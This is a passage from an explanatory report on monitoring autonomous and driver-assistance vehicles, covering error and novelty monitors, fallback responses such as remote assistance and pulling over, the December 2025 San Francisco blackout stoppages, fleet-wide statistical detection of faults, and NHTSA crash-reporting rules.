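Together the monitors rejected about half of the wrong results, but they also rejected many correct ones, so the error rate among accepted images fell only from 20.2% to 17.7%. Rejecting images at random would not have changed the error rate, and the novelty monitor did hardly any better. The error monitor caught almost as many wrong results as the novelty monitor, with less than half as many false alarms.

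The monitors' ranking reversed when the researchers damaged the images. Under the heaviest noise, the network failed on 82% of the images. The novelty monitor rejected every image, which is a sensible response to a broken camera. The error monitor caught only 6% of the failures, probably because the noise disrupted the internal values it relies on. Each monitor caught only about 16% of the failures caused by moderate frosted-glass blur.

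The paper recommends running the ODD and novelty checks before the network and the error check after it, but concludes that there are too many false alarms for safety-critical use. It tested simple monitors on an aviation task, and more advanced ones may do better on cars.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a more specific error check. Engineers first identify the internal features a network relies on for its answer, and a monitor then rejects any output for which those features are absent. In a car, the monitor might reject an estimate of a pedestrian's distance if the network had not detected where the pedestrian's feet meet the road. It could catch a confident but wrong answer to a normal-looking image, which confidence scores and pixel statistics would both miss. It would not catch an error in which all the right features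 were present but the network combined them badly.

Prediction errors are a more direct signal, because the system can soon compare each forecast with what happened. In Phoenix, Waymo's software incorrectly predicted the motion of a pickup that a tow truck was pulling backwards. As the car approached, the pickup's actual path should have kept diverging from the forecast. A monitor could have detected this without recognising the pickup, the tow truck or the unusual angle between them, provided it could gather enough evidence in the time the car had left.

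## Deciding what happens after an alarm

An alarm improves safety only if the response to it does less harm than carrying on. Novelty detectors raise so many false alarms that the response to most alarms needs to be one that does little harm when nothing is wrong. The possible responses, from mildest to most severe, are for the car to drive more cautiously, ask a person for help, leave the road or stop in its lane, and for the operator to restrict the whole fleet.

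### Driving more cautiously

Slowing down is the right response to hazards that shorten the view ahead or lengthen braking distance, such as fog or a wet road. A car needs 38 metres to stop from 50 km/h but 17 metres from 30 km/h, based on the wet-road figures in the taxi specification. A false alarm delays the passenger by a few seconds, so developers of both driverless and supervised cars can let fairly weak evidence trigger this response.

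Slowing down can still cause a crash if the car brakes sharply for no visible reason or crawls along a motorway. It also does little to protect a car that drives into deep flood water.

### Handing control to the driver

A driver-assistance system can hand a problem to the driver, but the driver needs time to react. *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies and found an average takeover time of about 2.7 seconds. Many of those studies used urgent situations, in which people react faster. *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take over when there was no emergency. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control. The median was about 4.6 seconds when drivers were only monitoring the car and 6.1 seconds when they also had another task.

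At 110 km/h, a car covers 82 metres in 2.7 seconds and then needs another 78 metres to stop on a dry road. If fog limits visibility to 130 metres, a driver who is warned when an obstacle appears has only 1.7 seconds to start braking. The system therefore has to warn the driver, and should slow the car, when the fog begins to affect its cameras. At 60 km/h, the driver would have 6.4 seconds to start braking with the same visibility.

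Even these times may be optimistic, because a driver can grab the wheel before understanding the situation. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers level 3 lane-keeping systems, generally requires the car to wait at least ten seconds after a takeover request before starting its own emergency stop. By comparison, Tesla's late or missing alerts in fog and glare left drivers almost no time.

### Asking remote assistance

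A driverless car can send questions to remote assistance staff, who might confirm that a road is closed or suggest a path round an obstacle. The car still does the driving and can reject their advice. Aurora (2026) and six other companies described their procedures in letters to US Senator Edward Markey. According to Waymo's letter, an answer takes seconds on average, and the car resolves the vast majority of its questions before anyone replies.

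Remote assistance works best when the car is stopped or moving slowly and a person can interpret something the software cannot. It is too slow to avoid a collision, and the advice can be wrong. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites a federal investigation which found that a Waymo car relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant and passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended. All seven companies had assured the senator that their cars would ignore dangerous advice.

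The senator's report also raises concerns about transmission delays, which for Waymo are typically 150 milliseconds one way to its US centres and 250 to those abroad. It cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but Waymo's assistants do not drive the cars. When a stationary car is waiting for advice, a quarter of a second matters much less than the wait for an assistant to become free.

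That waiting time depends on staffing. On 17 February 2026, Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43, according to its *Advice, not control*. About half worked in the US and half in the Philippines. Waymo does not appear to have published a newer figure. If the number of assistants has not changed, each now covers 64 vehicles. Chinese regulators used to require roughly one remote operator for every three vehicles but have since relaxed the rule, according to a commentary quoted by Human Progress.

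The ratio means little without the number of requests, which all seven companies refused to disclose. Motional told the senator that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%. So the reasons for its remote interactions have changed, but the total number could have risen or fallen.

### Leaving the road or stopping in the lane

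If a car cannot continue its trip but can still drive safely, it should usually leave the flow of traffic. Aurora says its driverless trucks would do this if an assistant failed to answer, for example by pulling off a freeway. Waymo and Zoox also say their cars can pull over without a connection.

To pull over, a car must find a safe space and sometimes cross other lanes to reach it, perhaps with a faulty sensor. A dense city may have no free kerb space. The place where the car stops can also be worse than the road. In Atlanta, a Waymo car reportedly pulled over into a flooded car park with a passenger inside.

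Stopping in the lane makes sense when moving any further would be more dangerous, for example after a steering failure. On a fast road, drivers behind may not expect a stationary car. In a city, the main harm may be that the car blocks traffic. If a lane carries 600 vehicles an hour and one car blocks it for 20 minutes, 200 vehicles will arrive behind it and, at 7 metres each, form a queue 1.4 kilometres long unless some can turn off.

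Some companies let staff move a stranded car. Tesla's assistants can drive one at up to 10 mph as a last resort. Waymo has a tool for prompting a stopped car to move from a high-speed lane onto the shoulder at 2 mph, but as of February had used it only in training.

Engineers usually count a stop as a minimal risk condition, even though the car may not have stopped somewhere sensible. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith argues for a minimum standard. He writes that a system arguably belongs at level 3 rather than level 4 if it waits for help in an active lane where a human driver would not stop.

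### Restricting the whole fleet

When many cars face the same hazard, an operator can close an area, exclude a type of road or stop taking bookings without waiting for every car to recognise the problem. Waymo, for example, paused driverless freeway rides nationwide (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*).

Pausing a service does not take every car off the road, however. Waymo reduced its Bay Area fleet before a storm on 18 November 2026 and suspended the service at about 11 am, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. One car still blocked a flooded intersection in San Francisco, and another became disabled elsewhere in the city. Campbell (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that several cars caused traffic jams.

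An unnecessary pause can also reduce safety. If Waymo's 4,488 cars each drive 50,000 miles a year, the fleet covers about 614,000 miles a day. Based on Waymo's crash figures, human drivers would have about two more injury crashes than Waymo's cars over that distance. A one-day pause would add fewer crashes than that, since nobody would replace the empty trips and some passengers would take a bus or stay at home.

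### The San Francisco power outage

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Smart Cities Dive reports that the main outage began at 1:09 pm and peaked two hours later at about 130,000 customers.

Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also requests confirmation from remote assistance that it can go, and waits for the answer. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution during its early deployment, according to its *Autonomously navigating the real world*.

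The arrangement worked for the first few hours. In a January filing with the state's Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) said that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm. At about 5 pm, confirmation requests rose far above normal and answers took longer. Some cars stayed at intersections while they waited. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm and tried to park its cars or send them back to depots, some of which had also lost power.

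Waymo has not explained why requests surged at 5 pm, when many signals had been dark for hours. The sun had just set, which may have lowered the cars' confidence, and traffic was getting worse. One passenger, Michele Riva, said his car kept moving in a quieter district but stopped at a busy dark intersection that many people were crossing on foot (Mijares Torres, 2025, *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*). He tried to reach customer support for about three minutes, then got out and walked home.

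The 829 cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area, an average of almost two each. Some accounts mistakenly describe these stops as more than 1,500 stalled cars. The total also includes ordinary traffic delays. In over 96% of cases, the car eventually drove on by itself. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that people had to retrieve cars at least 63 times.

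*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes how stopped autonomous cars delayed emergency services and public transit. One Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Firefighters at a substation fire had to move another so that more crews could get in, and a third blocked a unit on its way to a different fire. An immobilised car also held up a public transit vehicle for 41 minutes.

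Getting help from the company was also slow. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on those calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Reports of obstructions peaked between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended the service. Mayor Daniel Lurie said he called Waymo's chief executive and asked for the cars to leave the road immediately, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*.

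SFMTA had seen one warning sign six months before the blackout, when the hotline failed during an earlier activation of the city's emergency centre. On 8 June 2025, dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls without getting an effective response, and Waymo acted only after a text from the mayor.

Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that at a hearing on 9 January, a Waymo representative acknowledged a "small number of instances" in which stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles. The company said the number of stops was confidential but published it three weeks later.

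A sudden rise in questions about dark signals now triggers an internal alert at Waymo, and staff can mark a whole region as having a blackout. Waymo's Chinmay Jain told city leaders in March that cars in a marked region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark lights (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Waymo also gave its hotline staff more training and began sorting operational problems by priority. It would not tell the city its ratio of remote staff to cars, how long the disabled cars had blocked traffic, or when it would have more capacity.

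The regional alert does not solve the problem of intersections controlled by police. During the blackout, officers directed traffic at some intersections, where a car following the four-way-stop rule could drive against their signals. Hogan reports that Waymo was still recalling its software over manually controlled intersections in November 2026.

Outside experts thought Waymo should have been ready. Missy Cummings of George Mason University, a former adviser to NHTSA, said "California loses power all the time", and in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) she called for regulation of remote assistance. Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Some experts also suspected that the cars had lost their mobile connections,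 but Waymo later blamed the backlog.

Koopman's description fits most of the evidence. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, at least four for every recorded stop, so they could generally drive through them. The confirmation checks had worked in smaller outages with a smaller fleet. But the cars' software also contributed, because waiting indefinitely in traffic for an answer is a poor fallback.

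### How a backlog can stop a fleet

Remote assistance can become overloaded suddenly. As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose 1,000 driverless cars each send one request an hour, and each request takes an assistant 30 seconds. That is 30,000 seconds of work an hour, enough to keep about 8 people busy, so a team of 20 would usually answer at once.

If a power cut raises the rate to ten requests per car, the cars send 10,000 requests an hour. Each assistant can answer 120, so the team of 20 can answer only 2,400, or 24% of them. Keeping up would take about 83 people.

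The queue eventually levels off because a waiting car does not drive on to the next dark signal and send another request. It stops growing when the moving cars send requests only as fast as the staff can answer them. At that point, 240 cars are moving and 760 are standing still, with an average wait of about 18 minutes. Half the fleet would be stationary within seven minutes of the power cut, before a manager had much chance to call in more staff.

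Real traffic could make this worse, because a waiting car can trap others behind it, including cars whose questions staff have already answered. Smith saw robotaxis blocking one another in pictures from San Francisco. He suggests that an operator may have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if its system treats each car separately. He has also seen poor systems for sorting and assigning requests elsewhere in the industry, and speculates that such systems could lengthen delays beyond what a staff shortage would cause.

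### Stoppages in Wuhan and on the Fourth of July

At least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in Wuhan on the evening of 31 March 2026, according to a traffic police officer quoted in Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026) reports that cars stopped without pulling over, some in the middle lanes of ring roads. The police began to receive calls at 8:57 pm and went to the scene with Apollo Go staff, according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026).

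Some passengers were stuck for hours. Wang's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* reports no known injuries, although videos appeared to show other vehicles hitting stopped cars from behind. China then suspended new licences for autonomous vehicles, according to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China halts new Level 4 robo-taxi licenses*.

The police blamed a "system failure", which could mean a fault in the cars' software, the network or a central server. If a server or network failed, the cars should still have been able to pull over by themselves. Either the failure disabled that ability too, or Baidu had designed the cars to stop in their lanes. More remote staff would not have helped in either case.

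Waymo had another mass stoppage in San Francisco on 4 July 2026, when crowds leaving a fireworks display caused gridlock. Some of its electric cars ran out of charge while stuck in traffic and blocked the road, according to *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026). Waymo employees and the fire department took several hours to clear them. A car in slow traffic needs enough charge to reach a safe stopping place, so an operator has to recall or reroute cars well before their batteries run low.

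### Comparing the remedies

The table uses the same 1,000-car example to compare remedies for an overloaded service. It shows how many cars would be standing still once the queue had levelled off. Unless otherwise noted, there are 20 assistants and each car sends ten requests for every hour it spends moving.

| Change | Cars standing still |
|---|---|
| None | 760 of 1,000 |
| Twice as many assistants | 520 of 1,000 |
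| Half as many requests | 520 of 1,000 |
| Half as many cars on the road | 260 of 500 |
| Cars act alone after waiting two minutes | About 265 of 1,000 |
| 80% fewer requests | Fewer than 20 of 1,000 |

Doubling the staff or halving the requests would halve each assistant's workload, but the extra staff would have little to do on an ordinary day. Zoox says it can bring in more assistants, move work between centres or make fewer robotaxis available when its staff are stretched. These measures work better before the streets are jammed, because cars returning to a depot may also need help.

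The largest improvement comes from sharing information across the fleet, as Waymo now does with its blackout regions. One person can determine whether an area has lost power on behalf of hundreds of cars, but a mistake would spread to all of them. If the operator marked too large an area, cars might mistake a working signal they could not see clearly for a dark one and run a red light. The shared message should therefore help a car interpret what it sees, without overriding a visible red light or a police officer.

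Letting cars act alone after a time limit is the only remedy in the table that would still work if the mobile network failed. In the example, though, cars would act without advice about 5,000 times an hour. This may be reasonable at a dark signal if assistants almost always answer "yes", but a car that gets no answer about flood water should stay out. Developers could check, for each type of question, how often an assistant's answer changes the car's plan, and then test the cars with remote assistance switched off.

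A regulator could also limit how many cars depend on one service. In the example, 20 assistants could support about 260 cars, or 13 each, during the blackout without a lasting queue. With 80% fewer requests, they could support about 1,220. A fixed ratio of staff to cars would not reward companies for reducing requests, so a limit based on performance in a simulated emergency would be better.

SFMTA has asked for something similar. It wants the state to require emergency plans that match the size of each driverless fleet, take account of how the fleet performed in past emergencies, and change as the fleet grows. It also wants companies to rehearse those plans with city agencies, on the road where necessary, and tell cities how many stops occur, where, and how long they last. Waymo told the Utilities Commission that the blackout had raised no safety or reliability issue for the state's new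 rules to address. That is hard to accept after a 40-minute ambulance delay, particularly as an earthquake could cut both power and the mobile network when many more people need ambulances.

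## Finding problems in the records of the whole fleet

Most faults are harder to notice than a blackout that stranded hundreds of taxis, because they are spread thinly across the fleet. Suppose a fault makes each driverless taxi brake for no reason about once a year. One car's records would show nothing odd, but a fleet of 4,488 would brake this way about 12 times a day. The operator can also compare cars to narrow down the cause. If 20 cars each brake once at the same corner, the cause is probably something about that corner, perhaps a reflective sign or a mistake in the map. If one car brakes 20 times at different corners, a mechanic should check its sensors.

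Robotaxi operators can record almost anything their cars do, but some privately owned cars with driver assistance send back very little.

### From an event to an engineer

Cars record more than they can send. If a taxi's sensors produced 100 megabytes a second after compression (an assumed figure), ten hours of driving would produce 3.6 terabytes, and 4,488 taxis would produce 16 petabytes a day. Developers therefore choose triggers that make a car save and upload a short clip. Useful triggers include a collision, hard braking, a question to remote assistance, a forecast that turned out badly wrong and, in a supervised car, the driver taking over. Ten 30-second clips a day would come to 30 gigabytes per car, less than 1% of what the car records.

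Triggers catch only what developers thought to look for, so cars should also upload some clips from random moments. These clips can reveal common failures that no trigger covers, though they will seldom include rare ones. Each car also has to report how far it drove in each kind of condition, so that developers can calculate how often events occur per mile.

Software then groups similar clips by place, weather, software version and the objects nearby, and staff check the groups. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes this step for BMW's level 3 system for privately owned cars. In its example, a team works around the clock to analyse every manoeuvre that brings a customer's car to a minimal risk condition. If unexpected clusters appear in one region or on one stretch of road, the team uses preset criteria to decide whether to shut the system down there immediately.

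Those criteria have to allow for coincidence. Suppose a fleet makes 200 such manoeuvres a week, spread evenly over 10,000 stretches of road. Two will fall on the same stretch about twice a week by chance, but three will do so only about once in a year and a half. If two were enough to close a stretch, roads would be closed every week because of coincidence. Real traffic is uneven, so a busy junction needs a higher limit than a quiet street.

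Next, the operator divides the number of events in each group by the miles driven in those conditions. If a group has few miles, the operator can pull its estimated rate towards the fleet average, as Jang did for insurance prices.

Finally, engineers look for the cause of the flagged cases, which often also go into the training data. In what Abbaspour and colleagues call a data flywheel, the developer flags wrong predictions, corrects their labels, retrains the model and sends it back to the cars. According to their paper, Waymo uses a "Critic" model to flag poor driving in its driverless miles and feeds those cases into a simulator for further training. Tesla's version draws on more than 9 billion miles of supervised driving. A developer should keep some of the flagged cases out of training so that it can use them to test the repair.

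### Testing whether a rate has changed

Weekly counts rise and fall randomly, so the operator needs a rule for deciding when a rise is due to more than chance. CUSUM, the running total that can detect a change in one car's prediction errors, also works on counts from a whole fleet.

Suppose a driverless fleet normally averages 8 needless hard stops a week, and the operator wants to know if the rate has doubled to 16. If the stops are independent, the operator can give a week with x such stops a score of x ln 2 − 8, which is the logarithm of how many times more likely that count is at the doubled rate than at the normal one. The operator adds up the weekly scores and resets the total to zero whenever it would become negative.

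A week with 8 stops adds −2.5 to the total, so in normal times the total stays near zero. A week with 16 stops adds +3.1, so after two such weeks the total is 6.2, which passes an alarm threshold of 5.

A fleet a hundredth the size would average 0.08 stops a week, or 0.16 after the rate doubled. Its total would then rise by an average of only 0.031 a week and take about three years to reach 5. By then, the developer would have replaced the software many times.

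The larger fleet finds the fault sooner, but the fault has done no less harm by then. At the time of the alarm, the larger fleet has had 32 stops and the smaller fleet about 26, so the fault has caused roughly 13 to 16 extra stops in either case. Each further week before the repair adds eight more in the large fleet, so a quick repair is much more valuable there.

With a threshold of 5, false alarms for a single rate are at least e⁵ (about 148) weeks apart on average. That is tolerable for one rate, but an operator tracking 1,000 rates for different faults and districts could have about seven false alarms a week. Each would take up engineers' time or, if the operator responded by closing a district, interrupt some of the service. Raising the threshold to 12 would reduce this to at most one false alarm in about three years, but detecting a doubling from 8 to 16 would take four weeks instead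 of two.

Dividing the data into districts delays detection more. If the 8 weekly stops were spread evenly over 50 districts, each district would average 0.16 stops a week. With a threshold of 12, the operator would need nearly four years to detect a doubling in one district. It should therefore test the fleet total as well as the districts, and accept that only large local changes will show up quickly.

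The expected number also has to account for miles driven and weather. Suppose the fleet drives 4 million miles a week and has one needless stop per million miles in dry weather and five in rain. With 1 million of those miles in rain, the expected number is 8 stops. With 3 million in rain, it is 16, and an alarm still based on 8 would go off after two such weeks even though the software was no worse. The change in the operational profile is worth knowing about, but the remedy might be a tighter rain limit rather than a search for a new bug.

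People outside the companies usually can't make this correction. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) examined public reports of incidents with self-driving cars and found zero to four a month, with none in 57% of months. Over the same period, deployment grew roughly a hundredfold. The paper concludes that this growth dominates the record and hides any change in each car's safety.

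### Using the fleet's record to judge one car

A fleet-wide accident rate may be wrong for a car that spends its time on unusually difficult roads. In *Dynamic safety assessment of Autonomous Vehicle based on Multivariate Bayesian Inference (DyAVSA)*, Popov (2025) proposes a solution for cars at automation levels 4 and 5. The method estimates the accident rate in each condition from the whole fleet's data, and how often a car meets each condition from that car's data alone.

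1. The developer divides the operational design domain (ODD) into conditions that do not overlap, such as motorway in rain.
2. For each condition i, the assessor describes the accident rate per mile with a Beta distribution, Beta(a, b), whose average is a/(a + b). After N miles and r accidents in that condition, it becomes Beta(a + r, b + N − r).
3. A Dirichlet distribution describes the car's operational profile. It has one number for each condition, and each mile driven in a condition adds one to that number. Dividing a number by the total gives the expected share of driving.
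4. The car's overall rate is the sum of each share multiplied by the rate in that condition.

Popov's example has five driving conditions and five vehicles that each drive 100 miles. Vehicle 1 drives 45 miles in the condition with the lowest expected accident rate and only 7 in the condition with the highest, where vehicle 3 drives 45. In one version no vehicle has an accident, and in the other vehicle 3 has two. Popov plots full probability curves. The table gives the average rates, in accidents per 1,000 miles, that follow from the same starting values.

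| Evidence | Vehicle 1 | Vehicle 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Before driving | 2.29 | 2.29 |
| No accidents, own record only | 2.15 | 3.00 |
| No accidents, fleet's rates | 1.89 | 2.57 |
| Two accidents, own record only | 2.15 | 4.03 |
| Two accidents, fleet's rates | 2.19 | 3.43 |

Vehicle 3's estimate gets worse after 100 miles without an accident, because those miles showed that it drives mostly in bad conditions. Vehicle 1 had no accidents in either version, but with shared data its estimate rises from 1.89 to 2.19 after vehicle 3's two accidents. Sharing also reduces uncertainty. Vehicle 1's own 7 miles in the worst condition narrow the spread of its estimate for that condition by about 2%, while the fleet's 127 miles narrow it by 30%.

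Popov suggests that a manufacturer could use such estimates to warn or recall only the cars whose driving conditions make them too dangerous. This would be more useful for privately owned cars, which people drive in very different places, than for robotaxis that share the same streets.

The numbers are invented because Popov looked for accident records in the US, Britain and Germany and found none with enough detail. The accident rates are also thousands of times higher than Waymo's injury-crash rate, so they probably understate the value of pooling. At Waymo's rate, a taxi driving 50,000 miles a year would have about one injury crash every 30 years, so its own record would be almost useless.

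The model's assumptions are a bigger worry. It assumes that miles are independent, that every mile within a condition is equally risky, and that each car identifies the condition correctly. It also assumes that the rates in different conditions are unrelated, although one software fault could raise several at once. Popov shows that allowing for such a link makes very high overall rates more probable, but leaves open how an assessor should measure the link.

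### Hard braking and near misses

Because crashes are rare, developers also count milder events, called leading indicators, hoping to find a problem before anyone is hurt. Hard braking is the easiest to record. Other indicators measure how close two road users came to colliding. Time to collision is the gap between them divided by their closing speed, so a car 20 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres a second has a time to collision of 2 seconds. Post-encroachment time is the time between one road user leaving a spot and another reaching it.

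The best recent evidence on hard braking comes from human drivers. *From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026) compared hard-braking rates from Google's Android Auto with ten years of police-reported crashes in California and Virginia. Hard braking appeared on 18 times as many road segments as crashes did. Segments with more hard braking also had more crashes, after adjusting for road type, ramps and the number of lanes. One California freeway merge with more than 80 crashes in a decade had a hard-braking rate over 70 times the state's freeway average.

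The relationship between hard braking and crashes was much weaker in California than in Virginia. The regression coefficient on the logarithm of the braking rate was 0.02 in California and 0.23 in Virginia. If these are natural logarithms, a road with twice as much hard braking would have about 1.4% more crashes in California and 17% more in Virginia. Both results are statistically significant, but with more than 65,000 segments in each state, even a tiny effect can be. Li and colleagues suggest that local traffic, roads and driving habits explain the difference.

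*Measuring Braking Behavior Using Vehicle Tracking and Camera-to-Satellite Homography Rectification* (2026) cites a smaller study of eight intersections with traffic lights, which found a strong correlation between rear-end crashes and hard braking that began more than 400 feet before the stop line.

Neither result shows that hard braking predicts injuries. Li and colleagues counted police-reported crashes of any severity, and the intersection study counted rear-end crashes, the type in which Waymo's advantage over human drivers is smallest. The braking data in *From Lagging to Leading* also come from only one month, September 2025, so they can show which places are dangerous but not whether a place has recently become more dangerous.

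Driverless cars add a further difficulty, because a software update can change how readily they brake. A new version that stopped sooner for a child near the kerb might brake hard twice as often and injure fewer people. A version that failed to see a cyclist would not brake, so a narrow miss would leave no braking event. Near-miss measures don't depend on braking, but they would also miss the cyclist if they relied on what the car detected at the time. Developers can catch some of these misses by reprocessing recordings later with larger models that also use the frames after the event. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026), a review of safety measures for intersections and city streets, notes that research on roadside sensing, safety measurement and vehicle control uses largely separate vocabularies. Anyone combining near-miss results from these fields needs to check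 how each study defines its terms.

I would use hard braking to decide which clips engineers should watch, but not as evidence that a fleet is safe. Before using it as evidence of safety, a developer would have to show that districts or software versions with more hard braking later had more injuries.

### Problems the cars do not record

Manufacturers can miss even serious crashes. When NHTSA investigated Autopilot, Tesla's older driver-assistance system, it found crashes that the cars had never reported to Tesla. A car can send a report only if it has a mobile connection and its antenna survives. According to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), Tesla largely received data only when a crash set off an airbag or another explosive safety device, such as a seat-belt tensioner. Airbags deploy in 18% of police-reported crashes. Most of the other manufacturers NHTSA asked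 relied mainly on customers' claims to learn of crashes.

Other failures involve no crash. On 9 October 2026 NHTSA opened a review of a petition alleging that Tesla's driverless robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. NHTSA estimates that there are 1,000 of these robotaxis. Its *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists no crashes, and the petitioner's evidence was three links to videos. NHTSA has not yet decided whether to grant the petition. If the allegation is true, Tesla's records might not reveal the problem, because a car that failed to detect that a school zone was active would log its speed as legal.

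A log can also record a failure as a success. When a taxi stops in its lane, its log can show that it reached a minimal risk condition even if it is blocking an ambulance. In July 2026 the US Department of Transportation told developers to stop driverless cars from interfering with police, fire engines and ambulances, according to Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders*. Austin's school district reported Waymo cars passing stopped school buses, and a passenger described the missed floodwater in Atlanta.

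Operators should use such reports to search for similar events and to estimate how many are missing from the logs. A single complaint involving a school bus, for example, should prompt a search of the fleet's recordings for every encounter with one. To estimate what is missing, operators can compare complaints with the logs. Suppose the logs contain 40 events, outsiders report 20, and 10 appear in both. The logs contain half of the events that outsiders reported, so they probably contain about half of all events, which puts the total near 80. The true total is higher if conspicuous events are more likely to appear in both. The method also depends on someone taking the complaints, and during San Francisco's blackout, emergency dispatchers spent most of their calls to Waymo on hold.

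### What companies must report to NHTSA

NHTSA's main source of crash reports for both kinds of system is its Standing General Order, first issued in 2021. The current version took effect on 16 June 2025. It applies to companies that NHTSA has named (106 as of May 2026) and covers crashes on public roads in which the system was in use at any time from 30 seconds before the impact.

| Deadline | Automated driving systems | Driver assistance (level 2) |
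|---|---|---|
| Five days after the company learns of the crash | A death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user struck, or a vehicle towed away | The same, except towing |
| The 15th of the next month | Other crashes with property damage, if it probably exceeds $1,000, the car hit something, or no other vehicle was involved | None |

Under the order, a car can be "involved" in a crash without touching anything, for instance if its braking allegedly caused two other cars to collide. But the order would not cover most of the stops during San Francisco's blackout, or a car speeding past a school.

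In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (May 2026), NHTSA kept these rules unchanged and said it plans to turn the order into a regulation. It expects about 3,700 reports a year on driver assistance and 5,400 on automated driving systems, not counting updates. Some commenters had asked it to require reports of near misses and total mileage. NHTSA refused both, saying that reporting near misses would increase the burden on companies and that the order is an "early-warning mechanism", not a way to compare companies.

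People use crash reports submitted to NHTSA to compare manufacturers, but the comparison can mislead them because some manufacturers learn of a larger share of their crashes than others. Suppose manufacturer A has 100 reportable crashes and learns of 80 through its cars' mobile connections, while manufacturer B has 200 and learns of 40 from customers. A would appear twice as dangerous as B, although it had half as many crashes. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* states that, for this reason, the reports are not statistically representative.

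Reports can also arrive late. In August 2025 NHTSA began an audit of Tesla after finding that the company had submitted some crash reports several months or more after the crashes. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection and said it had fixed the problem, according to Claims Journal (2025). NHTSA sent Tesla formal questions that October in *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025).

### What redaction hides

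Companies may ask NHTSA to withhold three parts of a crash report from the public: the version of the driving system, whether the car was inside its ODD, and the description of what happened. Without these, outsiders studying distributional shift cannot tell whether crashes increased after an update or whether fog played a part.

Most large carmakers publish their crash descriptions. *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026) found that GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota withhold almost none, while Tesla withholds 99.9%. Tesla also accounts for about 85% of all driver-assistance reports, so the public file describes only a small minority of these crashes. Lambert acknowledges that Tesla's customers probably drive more miles with such systems than any other carmaker's, and that a high count therefore doesn't prove its system is worse.

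Reporters have recovered some of the missing information by hand. Lambert's team takes the time, city and vehicle from a redacted report and looks for a matching crash in police statements and local news. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla's record month*, writes that Tesla reported a record 236 driver-assistance crashes for July 2026, including four fatal ones that the public had not connected with Autopilot or FSD. In November, Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, described more matches. A match establishes that the system was in use shortly before the crash, but not that the system caused it.

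Because the mileage is missing, the public depends on companies' own statistics. Tesla has typically published miles driven per deployment of an airbag or similar device. Comparing that figure with all police-reported crashes would make human drivers look more than five times worse than they would in a like-for-like comparison, because so few of those crashes set off an airbag. In June 2026 Senator Markey's office (2026) complained to NHTSA that Tesla appeared to have used misleading statistics to promote FSD, and blamed gaps in the agency's data collection for leaving such claims unchecked.

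NHTSA receives the withheld fields and can demand mileage during an investigation, so it can check more than the public can. Its objection that reporting would be a burden is weaker for mileage than for near misses. The agency estimates that the whole industry spends 19,208 hours a year complying with the order, roughly ten full-time jobs. If 110 companies each spent an hour a month reporting mileage, that total would rise by about 7%. Some makers of driver assistance do not know how far customers drive with the system switched on, but robotaxi operators know their own mileage, so NHTSA could start with them.

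## Updating software, repairing faults and entering new cities

When engineers trace a fault to the software, they release a new version, which has no safety record yet. With conventional code, they can often work out which functions an edit affects. Retraining a neural network can change all of its parameters, so a model retrained on more examples of flooded roads may also behave differently around cyclists. Entering a new city also weakens existing safety evidence, because the same software faces different conditions there.

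Most of a car's behaviour stays the same after a change, so rebuilding its safety record from zero each time would be excessive. Developers of both driverless and supervised cars instead try to show which parts of the old record still apply.

### How much of the old record still counts

A regression test checks that a new version can still do what earlier versions did. Engineers keep a library of recorded and simulated scenes, run each new version through all of them, and investigate any scene that the new version gets wrong but the previous one got right. They add scenes to the library each time they repair a fault. Passing these tests is weak evidence that the new version will handle scenes outside the library.

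Engineers can also run the old and new versions on the same logged drives to see where they would drive differently. If the versions differ in a share c of miles, and the new version's rate of serious events in those miles is r, the changed driving contributes c × r to the overall rate. The old version's record still applies to the remaining miles.

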